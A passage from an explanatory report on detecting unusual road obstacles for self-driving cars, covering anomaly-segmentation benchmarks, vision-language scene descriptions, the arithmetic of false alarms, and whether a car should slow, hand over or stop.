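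Most tests report average precision and FPR95. Average precision, also used in the object-detection scores described earlier, is 100 when the software ranks every anomalous pixel above every ordinary one. FPR95 is the percentage of ordinary pixels that the software wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the anomalous ones.

SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for large, unusual objects anywhere in a scene and another for small obstacles on the road. Fishyscapes includes street photographs with objects pasted into them and images of real obstacles from the Lost and Found collection. The newest results include those of *LARAD* (2026), which also uses the layout of the scene, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which needs no retraining.

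| Test | Method | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, large anomalies | LARAD | 96.59 | 2.51 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, large anomalies | Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation | 92.83 | 2.89 |
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | LARAD | 97.97 | 0.04 |
| Lost and Found, road area only | PixOOD, small version | 87.46 | 1.81 |
| Lost and Found, whole image | PixOOD, small version | 0.20 | 70.49 |

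A method that scores well on one test does not necessarily score well on others. On the Fishyscapes set with real obstacles, LARAD reaches an average precision of 77.81, compared with 93.55 for the full PixOOD.

The last two rows show the same detector on the same images. Standard tests score only the road area, so false alarms on buildings or trees do not count. When de Martino and colleagues scored the whole image, the detector had to flag 70 percent of the ordinary pixels to catch 95 percent of the obstacles. A car can also limit its check to the road area, which is sensible for lost cargo. But the software must then locate the road exactly, and it will not check a horse on the verge until the horse steps onto the tarmac.

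The tests are also small. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) lists 60 images for RoadAnomaly and 110 for the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, 100 of which form the hidden test. A camera recording 25 images per second takes 100 images in four seconds. Such a test can show that a detector finds strange objects, but not how often it would raise an alarm on an ordinary commute.

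Synthetic data offers more images. In *AD4AD* (2026), Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues compared eight detectors on AnoVox, the largest synthetic dataset of its kind, and concluded that the methods transfer effectively to road scenes. But simulated streets are likely to lack much of the dirt, glare and clutter that cause false alarms on real ones.

On a computer suited to vehicles, the original PixOOD handled 4.26 images per second at a width of 640 pixels, so a car at 65 miles per hour covered almost 7 metres between results. De Martino and colleagues raised this to as many as 75 images per second. However, shrinking the images loses detail. An obstacle 20 pixels wide in the original 2,048-pixel-wide image is only 6 pixels wide at 640, less than half a patch.

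#### Describing the scene in words

A planner cannot work out how to respond from an anomaly score alone. Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, might provide guidance on this. The main test is CODA-LM, a set of questions about the corner cases in CODA, a 2022 collection of driving scenes with unusual objects. A language model grades the answers.

*Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) reports scores out of ten for a model called UniVLT: 7.25 for describing a marked region, 5.18 for describing the whole scene and 5.62 for suggesting what the driver should do. The 5.18 was the best result in its comparison. The tasks are graded separately, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that models describe an object better when someone has pointed it out, which does not happen in a moving car.

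*Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) reports scores out of 100 for region descriptions, by type of object. A model trained for CODA-LM scored 86.2 for traffic cones, 73.8 for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and 68.8 for "other" objects. The lower score for "other" objects matters most here, because a car needs descriptions mainly for objects outside the usual classes.

Vision-language models can also reduce false alarms. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) uses one to suppress alarms in the background, and improved on its baseline detector by 6.4 points on one SegmentMeIfYouCan dataset. Large models respond slowly, so *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) studies whether they can watch for anomalies with little delay. A slower model could still advise a car that has already stopped.

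### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector that catches nearly all dangerous novelties can raise mostly false alarms, because such novelties are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of them and raises one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres, and that a dangerous novelty occurs once in 100,000 kilometres. Over that distance the detector raises, on average, 100 false alarms and 0.99 correct ones, so just under 1 percent of its alarms are correct.

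Catching the last 1 percent of novelties would hardly change this result. Only fewer false alarms would.

| False alarms | False alarms per 100,000 km | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 km | 100 | 1% |
| One per 10,000 km | 10 | 9% |
| One per 100,000 km | 1 | 50% |
| One per 1,000,000 km | 0.1 | 91% |

Even a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres is hard to meet. At 60 kilometres per hour and 25 images per second, a car takes 1.5 million images over that distance, and the software can raise a false alarm on only one of them.

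The same arithmetic applies within a single lidar scan. *ReinSeg* (2026) tested a lidar and camera method on 193,879,969 points, including 87,499 from anomalous objects, or about one in 2,200. If a detector caught 95 percent of the anomalous points but also flagged 1 percent of the ordinary ones, it would flag 83,000 points correctly and 1.9 million wrongly. ReinSeg therefore reports the number of ordinary points flagged as well as the percentage. Software can discard many wrongly flagged points because they are scattered, while points from real objects form clusters, but a distant object may consist of only a few points.

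A developer can add a second check to filter out false alarms. If it passed 95 percent of the real alarms and only 1 percent of the false ones, almost half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The two checks have to make their errors independently, and two networks that use the same dazzled camera probably won't. A second check also takes time, as with the one-second pause that Uber added in Tempe.

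A detector whose alarms are correct only about 1 percent of the time can still be useful, depending on how the car responds. If missing something unfamiliar causes harm *H* and a needless response causes harm *C*, responding is worthwhile when *H* is more than about 101 times *C*. Easing off the accelerator easily meets that condition. Emergency braking on a busy motorway may not, because each false alarm risks a rear-end crash.

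Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year with the detector described above would get 15 false alarms a year and a real one about every seven years. Most people would learn to ignore the alarms, and a maker might be tempted to make them quieter. Tesla has faced the choice between fewer false alarms and fewer missed hazards in poor visibility. NHTSA asked the company which updates since April 2023 had reduced false braking in those conditions, and whether the system missed more real hazards as a result.

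### Slowing, stopping or asking for help

Slowing down is the least disruptive response and often the best. Cutting speed from 65 to 45 miles per hour shortens the braking distance from 60 to 29 metres and gives the sensors longer to identify whatever is ahead. It suits uncertain alarms because a false one delays the car by only a few seconds. In thick fog on a motorway, however, a slow car is a hazard to drivers behind who have not slowed.

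Handing over to the driver works when the problem develops gradually and the driver can see better than the car. With 50 metres of visibility, a driver who needs four seconds to respond can stop in time only if the car is travelling at 24 miles per hour or less, so the car should already be slowing when the alert sounds. A handover in low sun may fail because the glare affects the driver too.

A remote operator has more time if the car has already slowed or stopped. Remote operators can also handle false alarms that would be intolerable if each one triggered an emergency stop. A fleet covering two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, would send them about 3,200 false alarms and 32 real ones. At two minutes each, that is about 108 hours of work a week, which three people could do. But an operator who has correctly answered "go ahead" 99 times in a row may say it again when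 the hundredth alarm is real. Operators also can't see through fog or glare if their only view comes from the car's cameras.

Stopping protects people only if the car stops somewhere safe. A car that stops in a tunnel, on a level crossing or across the entrance of a fire station creates a new hazard. Moving to a better place can also be dangerous, as when Cruise's car dragged a woman while doing so. A motorway lane is among the worst places to stop. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* reports that both cars had stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. The danger is greater in poor visibility, because whatever blinded the car may also blind the driver behind it. On Interstate 17, the Toyota that the Tesla hit had stopped for an earlier crash in the same glare. A car that is losing its view on such a road should turn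 on its hazard lights, slow gradually and leave the traffic lanes, starting while it can still see the shoulder.
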